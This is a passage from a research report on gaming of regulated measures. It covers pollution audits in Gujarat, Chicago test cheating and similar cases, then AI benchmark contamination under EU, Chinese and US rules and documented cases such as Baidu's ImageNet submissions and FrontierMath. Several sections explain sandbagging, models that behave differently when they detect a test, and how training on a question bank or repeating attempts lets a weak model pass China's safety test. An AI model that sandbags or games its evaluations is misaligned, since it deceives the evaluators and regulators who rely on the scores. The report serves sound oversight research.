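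Banks have had an even more direct opportunity to game a regulated measure, because international rules let large banks calculate their own risk. The lower the estimated chance that borrowers will default, the less capital a bank must hold. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared German banks' estimates with the defaults that followed, and found the estimates too low by about half to one percentage point. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their official models implied, and were not just too optimistic.

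### Cases that a pattern in the figures exposed

Where no second measure exists, an investigator can look for figures that honest measurement would rarely produce. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) did this for primary schools in Chicago, where teachers and administrators had altered pupils' answer sheets. According to NBER's research summary, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, the stakes for teachers elsewhere included merit pay of up to $25,000 in California and, in some other states, a whole staff having to reapply for their jobs.

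Jacob and Levitt look for two signs of cheating in the same class. The first is an unexpected jump in scores, especially if they drop again the following year. The second is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers to hard questions. A gifted teacher can produce a large gain but is unlikely to produce identical runs of answers. Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. A teacher who coached pupils on the questions beforehand would probably have left fewer traces than one who changed the answer sheets afterwards. Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and Jacob and Levitt warn particularly about rules with a sharp cut-off.

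*Catching Cheating Teachers* describes a later test of the method in Chicago itself. In 2002 the city retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision, and scores fell sharply in the classrooms that the method had flagged. The city also retested classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers, and those kept their gains. Cheating therefore explains the fall in the flagged classrooms much better than luck does.

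Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether gaps in American air-quality data tend to occur when counties expect bad air. Counties issue public alerts when they forecast bad air, and local governments also run the air monitors. If monitors tend to shut down at those times, chance is a poor explanation. They first applied the test to a monitor in Jersey City and then to more than 1,300 monitors across the country, and found groups of monitors that fit this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

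The government required English ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood showed in 2006 that some services recorded far more response times just under eight minutes than just over. Actual response times would not change so abruptly at the target, so some staff must have been adjusting the records.

These methods can detect a problem more easily than they can measure its size. A spike in recorded times just below eight minutes does not show how long the patients actually waited, and a switched-off monitor leaves no reading to correct.

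### What insiders knew

Insiders often know about gaming long before anyone can measure it. For more than a year after the road tests, Volkswagen offered technical excuses that outsiders found hard to rule out. It admitted to its cheating software only in September 2015, when American regulators were refusing to approve its next models.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to submit an independent environmental audit every year. When a group of economists interviewed the regulator, the auditors and the factories, all of them agreed that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Actually taking the measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees. But the regulator could not tell which reports were false, so it could not act on this knowledge,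 and its review of the audits was mostly a formality.

### The Gujarat experiment

The economists then ran an experiment with the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The experiment is probably the best evidence in any field on how to stop this kind of gaming, because the economists measured both the false reports and the pollution, and assigned the remedy at random.

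Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996. Auditors visited each factory three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work.

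The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them stayed under the old system. Near the end, staff from independent engineering colleges visited a sample of factories in both groups without warning. They measured the same pollutants as the auditors had, in the same places and with the same technology. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.

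Under the old system, the auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for suspended particles, such as smoke and dust. In the backchecks, 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of factories as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 56% of backcheck readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings, so about a third of the auditors' passes were false.

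The auditors' readings clustered just inside the limit, but the backcheck readings did not. Both would have clustered there if the cause were innocent, such as factories spending just enough on cleaning their emissions to comply, or officials setting the limit where most factories already were. The backchecks also produced more very clean readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors apparently skipped the measurement and wrote down a narrow pass even where an honest reading would have looked better.

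A factory could also have cheated without its auditor's help. Audits were scheduled in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly on the day, much as American cities reduced pollution on monitored days. But audits in the reformed group were also scheduled in advance, and the gap between auditors and backchecks there was only about 5 points instead of 29. If factories in both groups prepared for audits about equally, false reporting by auditors accounts for at least four-fifths of the original gap.

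Auditors in Gujarat could invent a large improvement as easily as a small one, so the theory that gaming should be most common among those who narrowly miss a pass mark may not apply there. That theory assumed that larger artificial gains are harder to make. Many of the factories were far from compliance. At factories whose waste water received no further treatment, the average backcheck for one measure of organic pollution was 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. The invented readings clustered just inside the limit, where Duflo and colleagues suspect they were less likely to attract attention.

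### What each part of the reform did

The reform had four parts. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. They paid every auditor the same fee from a central fund, 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work. The engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

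The reform cut false passes by 23 of the 29 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at the reformed factories than at the others. The same firms reported differently when someone else chose and paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the reform still placed 39% of factories just inside the limit for particles, while the backchecks found 14% there.

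Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, though they have some weaker evidence about individual parts.

| Part of the reform | How it should help | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The factory cannot choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | None |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | Pay does not depend on the result, and it covers the cost of measuring | None for central payment; higher income alone is an unlikely cause, because firms in both groups were more honest only at the reformed factories |
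| Backchecks | An auditor risks discovery | Tentative: under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent backcheck |
| Bonus for accuracy | Honest work pays better | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, though without a separate comparison group for the bonus |

The parts also probably depend on one another. If auditors know that nobody will check their work, they can keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the checks. An auditor who is assigned at random but paid too little may not measure anything.

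About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups, including those that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no detectable change in air pollution. The effect was partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which makes the result sound more certain than it does in the paper.

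The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the worst factories, because the regulator was much more likely to penalize them severely. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave the dirtiest factories a strong reason to clean up, but gave those slightly over the limit very little reason to do so. Duflo and colleagues estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

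Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), an account by one of the experiment's funders, the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but still had no on-site backchecks four years later. A former official said the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. There was some separate evidence for backchecks but none for the two parts the state adopted. Nobody has shown that random assignment and fixed fees work without backchecks, and the economists' own reasoning suggests that they might not.

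India has since extended the idea nationwide. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors but leave audit fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits assigned by a project's owner among the auditors' duties, and it is unclear how this fits with random assignment.

An organization can still pay an auditor assigned to it through other contracts. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examines Chinese cities that awarded contracts to the firm assigned to run their air monitors. Measured air pollution dropped around the time the contracts were signed. This is consistent with the cities influencing the firm, although the air may also have become cleaner. Rules on auditors' independence would need to cover all business between an auditor and the organization it audits, not just the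 audit fee.

### Improvement alongside gaming

Defenders of targets reply that regulated parties usually improve and cheat at the same time, and that a distorted target can still do more good than no target. A fair amount of evidence supports this. The air in the American cities was cleaner one day in six. If 65% of the official improvement in European cars was false, then 35% was real. Some of that might have happened without the rule, since cars had been changing for other reasons, but Reynaert concluded in separate work that manufacturers responded with both better technology and gaming.

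Long waits for treatment fell much faster in England than in the rest of the United Kingdom after the government began to publish hospital ratings and threaten managers' jobs. Bevan and Hood accept that recorded performance improved dramatically, but argue that nobody had audited the figures well enough to know how much of the improvement was genuine. The lack of a second measure also harms honest managers, who cannot prove that their results are real.

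The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, where Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Anant Sudarshan later tested a market in pollution permits. J-PAL reports that the programme covered 344 factories in Surat fitted with devices that send live readings of their particle emissions. A randomly chosen half joined the market and cut their pollution by 20% to 30% relative to those under the ordinary rules. Because the devices monitored emissions continuously and both groups used the same kind, gaming is a much less plausible explanation than it would be for a rise in audit results. A rule based on a number can evidently change behaviour substantially when the number is hard to fake.

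### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Gujarat's auditors wrote down numbers that nobody had measured, and an honest repeat of the measurement showed they were false. Rerunning a benchmark would not reveal that a developer had trained a model on the test questions. The score is usually a correct count of right answers, so an independent evaluator would get the same inflated result. A backcheck for AI therefore has to use different questions, which adds uncertainty about whether they are equally hard.

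The fuel that a car burns on the road is close to what European regulators wanted to reduce, and anyone with a receipt and an odometer can measure it. General reasoning ability has no comparable unit. A second benchmark is only another sample of tasks, and it may share the faults of the first. The comparison with cars is better for narrow uses, such as a medical model whose diagnoses a hospital can later check against laboratory results.

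Volkswagen's software is more like a model that behaves differently when it detects a test than one that has memorised the answers. The cars could meet the emissions limit and did so in the laboratory, whereas a model that has memorised a medical exam may lack the ability the exam is meant to measure.

The statistical methods also need many similar cases. Jacob and Levitt could compare classrooms across a city, and Mu and colleagues had data from 1,300 monitors. A benchmark rule for the most capable AI models might apply to fewer than a dozen developers, too few to detect scores clustering just above a pass mark. Investigators could still look for patterns across the thousands of questions in one test, as Jacob and Levitt did within each classroom.

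Intent is also harder to infer for AI models. Teachers do not change answer sheets by accident, so a gap that would be nearly conclusive evidence of cheating in a Chicago classroom could, for an AI model, come from careless filtering of the training data.

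## What AI laws and standards say about benchmarks and test data

The Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets and the Gujarat auditors who invented readings broke existing rules. It is less clear whether an AI developer who trains a model on test questions breaks any rule, because that depends on which text applies and whether it is binding. A law binds everyone within its scope, while a code of practice binds only the companies that sign it. Guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

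### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on benchmarks in several places but does not ban training on them. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Its second paragraph requires the European Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not set a minimum score for developers to meet.

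The Act also defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of a system before it goes on sale. A lawyer could argue that questions no longer allow an independent evaluation once the model has trained on them. That reading seems reasonable, but it depends on the single word "independent". The Act's detailed data quality requirements also cover only high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models behind most chatbots.

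Benchmark results help determine how many duties the developer of a general-purpose model has. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks are among the tools for judging this. The law presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission may designate other models using criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, model size and number of users.

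Article 55(1)(a) requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. This duty is binding. A developer who relied on a contaminated test might well breach it, because careful developers already filter test questions out of their training data. But a regulator would have to prove what the state of the art requires. It may require developers to do little about reworded questions, since Spiesberger and colleagues could remove few of them.

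### The Code of Practice

The Act's wording is too general to guide an engineer, so the Commission had independent experts draw up more detailed commitments. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can show that it complies with Article 55. Companies choose whether to sign, and adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

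The Code's main provision on test data is in its glossary. Signatories promise that their full model evaluations will have "internal validity", meaning that the results are as accurate as science allows and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. The glossary lists eleven ways a company might demonstrate this, including "preventing use of test data in training", with train-test splits and canary strings as examples. A canary string is a unique marker in the test files that lets a developer find those files in its training data and remove them.

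This is much weaker than a prohibition. The eleven items are only examples, and canary strings are only an example within one of them. A company may try to show internal validity by other means, such as large samples and repeated runs. The list is introduced with "may be shown by, e.g." rather than "including", which the glossary elsewhere defines as introducing a set that is "the minimum required".

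The general standard of validity is stricter than the list. If leaked questions raise a score, the evaluation has a methodological flaw, and a signatory that knowingly relied on the score would break its commitment whatever else it had done. But the commitment covers evaluation, not training. A signatory that trains a model on a public biology test breaches the Code only if it then relies on that test, and it can avoid this by using a different one. If the Code prohibited training on test data, the company would be in breach as soon as it trained the model.

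This approach is reasonable, since contamination is often accidental and a leaked test is useless only for models that have trained on it, but it works only if someone knows which results to disregard. Before releasing a model, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report covering the tasks in each relevant evaluation, the scoring method and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The list of evaluation details to report does not mention overlap between the test and the training data.

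The standard of validity applies to the full risk assessment that signatories carry out before release and after certain later changes. The "lighter-touch" evaluations they run during development need not meet it, although the results help them decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary.

The Code's firmest commitments protect outside evaluators. Signatories normally have to give independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, and they promise not to train on the inputs or outputs from those tests without express permission. For external evaluations in the full risk assessment, they also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs without permission. These clauses prohibit particular acts and address the leak that occurs when evaluators send questions to companies' servers, but they do not cover a public benchmark that the developer downloads and runs itself.

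### China's pass mark

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets an explicit pass mark and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, as "GB/T" indicates, and not itself a law. Companies still have a strong reason to follow it, because it supports the system that requires providers of AI services that could influence public opinion to file with the authorities.

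The standard requires at least 90% of a model's outputs to be free of 31 safety risks. These include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, the disclosure of trade secrets and, for services such as medical information, serious inaccuracy. The 90% figure is in the body of the standard, while the test procedure and the figures for refusals are in an appendix "for reference".

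| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for automatic checking | At least 90% of outputs free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank prevents models from gaming the test by refusing every question. A model that did so would get full marks on the other two banks, because it would produce no unsafe content, but it would fail this one. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and culture, as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a general-purpose chatbot cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive topic.

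The standard offers much less protection against training on the test. Section 5.1 requires providers to make safety a main measure of a model's quality during training. One example it gives is to build a "safety risk test question bank", use it to optimise the model, and then test the model again. Under the appendix, assessors check the training records for measures of this kind. A record of training on test questions can therefore count towards compliance, although elsewhere it might be evidence of a breach.

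The bank in Section 5.1 and the bank for the 90% test have different names, and a careful provider could keep them apart. But no clause in the requirements for model safety or the methods for assessing it obliges the provider to do so. Providers must separate the computing environment that trains the model from the one that serves users. That rule is meant to prevent data leaks and improper access, and it would not keep a test question out of the training data.

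Training a model on dangerous questions is an ordinary way to make it safer, and the improvement may carry over to similar questions. Training on 2,000 such questions is probably useful, but a provider makes a mistake if it measures the improvement with the same 2,000.

### How a weak model could pass

If a provider trains its model on the whole question bank until it gives an acceptable answer to every question, the model will score 100% on any sample of 1,000 questions from that bank. Random sampling stops the provider from picking the easy questions, but it doesn't protect the test once the model has learned the whole bank.

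A model can reach an expected score of 90% by learning only part of the bank. By the earlier formula for memorised answers, it must learn half of the bank if it handles 80% of new questions acceptably, and a sixth if it handles 88%.

Providers must update the bank at least once a month, but the standard does not specify how many questions they must replace. Suppose a provider trains on last month's bank and then replaces 5% of the questions. Even if the model fails every new question, its expected score is 95%. If the provider replaces half the questions, a model that passes 80% of the new ones has an expected score of 90%.

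A weak model may also pass by luck. Suppose a model needs at least 900 acceptable answers on a sample of 1,000 new questions, and its true rate of acceptable answers is 88%. It will average 880, with a standard deviation of about 10, and will pass about 3% of the time. If the provider can make ten independent attempts and count only the best, the chance of passing rises to about 24%.

| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing once | Chance that the best of ten passes |
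|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 88% | 2.7% | 24% |
| 89% | 17% | 84% |
| 90% | 53% | more than 99% |

Repeated attempts therefore help models just below the mark far more than those well below it. The appendix sets no limit on attempts. Testing again after a real improvement is sensible, and Section 5.1 gives it as an example of good practice. The problem is discarding failed attempts. If an assessor combined all ten attempts by the 88% model, the model would almost never reach 90% over the 10,000 answers.

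The full procedure is somewhat stricter than this example, because a model has to reach 90% both when people check the answers and when software does. The 88% model would pass both less than once in a thousand tries if the two samples were independent, but they come from the same bank and may overlap, so its chance of passing is higher than that. The refusal tests are less precise, because their samples can be as small as 300. With a sample that small, a model that truly refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse would reach the 95% mark about one time in ten.

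Using questions the provider has never seen would prevent most of the gaming, though luck could still affect the result. The appendix doesn't specify who must write the question bank, and the standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside assessors. A regulator could therefore follow the same procedure with its own questions. Training on the provider's bank would then raise the score only as far as what the model learned also helped it answer the regulator's questions.

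### American and international guidance

The main US federal text on benchmarks is draft guidance called AI 800-2, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2026. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is meant to be adopted voluntarily by technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and the public could comment until 31 March. NIST also expects good evaluation practices to inform government and business purchases, so a contract could make the practices binding on a supplier.

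DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a Swiss cybersecurity site, reports that the draft recommends canary strings, which are markers used to check whether a model saw the test questions during training. This works against careless developers, but someone who wants to cheat can delete the marker and keep the questions. The draft also concentrates on tests of what models can do, according to a passage from its introduction quoted in *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton that urges NIST to broaden the scope. NIST has since moved on to other kinds of evaluation. In November 2026 it released a further draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. SI stands for super intelligence, and uplift means the extra help a person gets from a model.

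NIST also tests models on data that developers do not see. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a July 2026 scheme in which organisations submit models and NIST scores them on blind datasets, at first in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Because NIST withholds the questions, it does not have to rely on developers' promises not to train on them. Participation is voluntary, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets.

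Scale, a private company, has taken the same approach with NIST's AI centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* covers DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. A Scale executive told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Scale has an interest in this view because it makes such tests, but the evidence on public benchmarks also supports it.

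On 3 August 2026 the White House announced a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not disclosed the document or the metrics, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. This secrecy makes it harder for companies to prepare for particular questions. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests measure anything useful, or whether the framework restricts what companies may train on.

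State laws are binding, but the best-known one, California's SB 53, lets developers choose their own tests. The 2025 law covers the most powerful models and requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess models for dangerous capabilities. They must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards, which may give guidance such as NIST's some legal weight. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would presumably apply to a company that reported a safety score it knew to be inflated. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect a developer whose training data accidentally contained test questions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a broadly similar approach.

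The most practical advice on test data comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, announced the network's first guidance in July. That guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for third-party evaluators and puts no duty on developers. It still refers readers to the initial draft of AI 800-2.

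The network advises evaluators to consider that a model may score higher if it has trained on a benchmark's "contents or formats". This warning is broader than the EU Code's phrase "test data", because training on the format is a way of training on the test task. The network recommends keeping the questions or the answers private, but this would do little to prevent training on the format. It also advises evaluators to disable internet access where possible and to scan the records of a test for cheating.

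The document says that evaluators who adjust prompts and settings to get the best out of a model should do so on one set of questions and report the result on another. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning, 20–30% for the final score and a handful for early exploration, with no overlap. It calls failing to keep them separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

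The same precaution would solve much of the problem with China's question bank. A provider that used 70–80% of the bank to improve its model and kept the rest for assessment would need about 3,300 to 5,000 questions to have 1,000 left for the final sample. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the provider could instead write 1,000 separate questions for assessment. Either way, it would have to make sure that the reserved questions were not just reworded copies of the others.

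The network's guidance mainly covers tests of capability. It excludes tests of a model's safeguards, including automated tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, so the network did not write this advice for safety tests like China's. Evaluators could easily apply the advice to those tests too, but the guidance omits the tests on which developers have the clearest reason to want a high score.

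### When a low score is better for the developer

Developers want high scores on safety tests they must pass, but low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities that would bring extra duties. Under the AI Act, a model with weak benchmark results is less likely to count as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can also argue that the model is an exception. Signatories to the Code define risk tiers by what a model can do, and promise not to release a model whose risk they judge unacceptable. A low score on a test of knowledge about biological weapons, for example, could save a company a lot of money and time.

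Some exemptions in the Code depend on comparisons between models. A signatory does not have to arrange external evaluations of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition for this exemption is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant lightweight benchmark. Signatories also do not have to apply the Code's cybersecurity measures to a model that is less capable than one that anyone can download.

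A developer can deliberately lower a model's score, which researchers call sandbagging, by using a poor prompt, allowing too little computing time or testing a version of the model that refuses the questions. The developer could also train the model to fail the test questions. If a model can solve a share *p* of new questions and has learned to fail a share *c* of the test, its expected score is (1 − *c*)*p*. For example, a model that can solve 60% of new questions would score 30% after learning to fail half of the test.

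A ban on training on test questions would cover this last method but none of the others. Samwald and colleagues address the others in a separate commitment, which requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to bring out a model's full abilities, and at least match what someone trying to misuse it could achieve. Signatories must also minimise the risk that the model itself deceives its evaluators. An investigator should look for higher scores on fresh questions if they suspect sandbagging, and lower scores if they suspect memorisation.

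Accidental contamination usually raises scores, which is dangerous if a high score is taken to mean that a model is safe. If a high score triggers precautions, contamination leads to unnecessary ones instead.

| Use of the score | What the developer wants | Likely effect of accidental contamination |
|---|---|---|
| China's 90% pass mark | A high score | An unsafe model may pass |
| EU classification by capability | A low score | A weaker model may attract extra duties |
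| Comparison with a reference model in the EU Code | A score no higher than the reference model's | Depends on which model is contaminated |

If a reference model's benchmark score is inflated, a more capable new model can still meet the condition on benchmark scores. Suppose the reference model can solve 50% of new biology questions but scores 65% because it has memorised 30% of the test. A new model that has not trained on the test can solve 60% and scores 60%. It meets the condition despite being more capable than the reference model. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error and withholds the exemption if there are other reasonable grounds to expect a materially greater risk. Those safeguards might catch the mistake, but only if the signatory suspects that the old score is wrong.

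Companies have reasons not to sandbag on general benchmarks. Customers look for high scores in coding and reasoning, and a company that advertises such scores will find it hard to persuade a regulator that its model is weak. These reasons are much weaker for specialised tests of weapons knowledge, where a high score attracts few customers and may bring expensive regulatory duties.

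## Documented cases in AI

None of the best-documented AI cases involved a regulated benchmark such as China's 90% pass mark. The developers stood to gain publicity and customers rather than a licence, and the rules they faced were contest terms, leaderboard policies, private agreements or their own stated practices. The evidence ranges from server records to rumour, so it matters whether the conduct has been proved, admitted by the developer or only alleged.

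### Baidu and the ImageNet server, 2015

ImageNet ran the leading contest in image recognition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The organisers kept the answers for the test photographs on their own server. Teams could upload their predictions for scoring at most twice a week.

In a notice to contestants, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48. In one five-day period in March, the team made more than 40.

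Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58% on ImageNet, ahead of Google's 4.8%. Three days later, on 14 May, the organisers noticed irregularities. Baidu's team had not trained on the test answers, which never left the server. The organisers were concerned about adaptive overfitting in the choice of both the final program and the research methods.

Testing 200 programs probably lowered Baidu's best error rate only slightly, but its lead over Google was also small, at about 0.22 percentage points. An error rate of 4.58% measured on 100,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If chance affected each program's score independently, the best of 200 equally good programs would beat their average by about 0.18 points. Baidu's programs resembled one another, so the improvement from chance alone would have been smaller, though using the scores to guide research could have made the total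 improvement larger.

Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu then investigated, concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him. In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Wu called the cheating allegation baseless. He argued that the limit applied to each person, so the team paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions over the project. Even that reading would allow the five only ten submissions a week, and Wu acknowledged exceeding ten twice. It also doesn't explain why the team needed 30 accounts. The server records prove the excess submissions and Baidu admitted them, but Wu disputes that he knowingly broke a rule.

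The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results, and asked it to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months. News reports called this a ban, although the organisers worded it as a request in their notice.

### GPT-3's filtering error, 2020

OpenAI tried to remove any overlap between the benchmarks it planned to use and the training data for GPT-3, one of its early language models, although no outside rule applied. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, discloses that a bug in the filter left some of the overlaps in place. OpenAI found the error itself but considered retraining too expensive.

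OpenAI then tried to estimate how much having test questions in the training data had affected the model's scores. It flagged every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data and scored the model again on the rest. It flagged more than half of the questions on a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed.

OpenAI marked two results with an asterisk. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, OpenAI flagged 29% of questions, and the score fell by 3 percentage points without them. The score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, fell by a similar amount, so OpenAI suspected the flagged questions were simply easier. On Winograd, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, the score fell by 2.6%, and inspection found 132 of the puzzles in the training data. OpenAI withheld its results on five other benchmarks because the training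 data contained almost all of their text.

The flags were a rough guide to contamination. On three reading tests, OpenAI flagged more than 90% of questions, but every overlap it inspected contained only the passage, not the question or answer. Angulo and colleagues would call this derivative contamination. But a search for 13 matching words would often have missed reworded questions. The comparison also assumes that the unflagged questions were as hard as the flagged ones, which OpenAI acknowledged it could not guarantee.

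Nobody penalised OpenAI. The paper promised more aggressive filtering in future, and readers could discount the marked scores for themselves.

### GPT-4 and BIG-bench, 2023

The next OpenAI case involved BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers. Its creators had included a canary string in the files with a request to keep the data out of training, but there was no penalty for ignoring the request. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, had named BIG-bench as an example of a benchmark designed to resist leaks.

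OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses in a footnote that portions of BIG-bench were "inadvertently mixed into the training set". OpenAI discovered this in its own contamination check and left BIG-bench out of its results. How it happened is unknown because OpenAI kept the construction of its training data secret. The web crawl may have collected copies that had lost the benchmark's marker, which would be an accident, or OpenAI may not have searched for the marker properly, which would be closer to negligence.

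OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of the training set of GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, and disclosed this next to the score in the same report. GSM8K's creators published those questions for training, so using them was training on the test task and broke no rule. For exams written for people, such as the bar exam, OpenAI scored the model with and without the questions that appeared in its training data, and reported the lower score.

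### OpenAI and FrontierMath, 2024–2025

Keeping the questions off the internet should prevent accidents like GPT-4's. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, was supposed to be protected this way. Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned the problems from more than 60 mathematicians, who signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. Many people assumed that only Epoch AI would hold the questions.

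On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark on which earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper on the benchmark. One of the benchmark's contractors noticed that earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI, and complained in a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians involved had not known who was paying.

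Epoch AI then confirmed most of the complaint in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a reserved set. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without OpenAI's permission, but did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI accepted that it should have told them systematically.

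The funding, ownership and access are admitted, but training on the problems is only suspected, and OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the two organisations had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the 25% score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 independently.

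Several people in the discussion wanted the promise in writing. One of the mathematicians replied that a written promise would not help much, since outsiders might have no way to check compliance and developers often don't notice that they are training on test data. Others objected that a promise not to train would still let OpenAI score experimental versions of its model on the questions and keep the changes that raised the score. Baidu did something similar with ImageNet, but its submissions were recorded on someone else's server.

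Epoch AI's main safeguard was the reserved set. Besiroglu first said that OpenAI had not seen it, while the lead mathematician said it was still in development. Epoch AI later said that the set would contain 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. A set of that size would easily expose a model that had memorised most of the other answers, but it would not reliably detect modest score inflation, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

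OpenAI faced no penalty, and nobody had shown that it broke a promise. Epoch AI apologised and promised to disclose sponsors and data access from the start of future projects.

### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena, 2025

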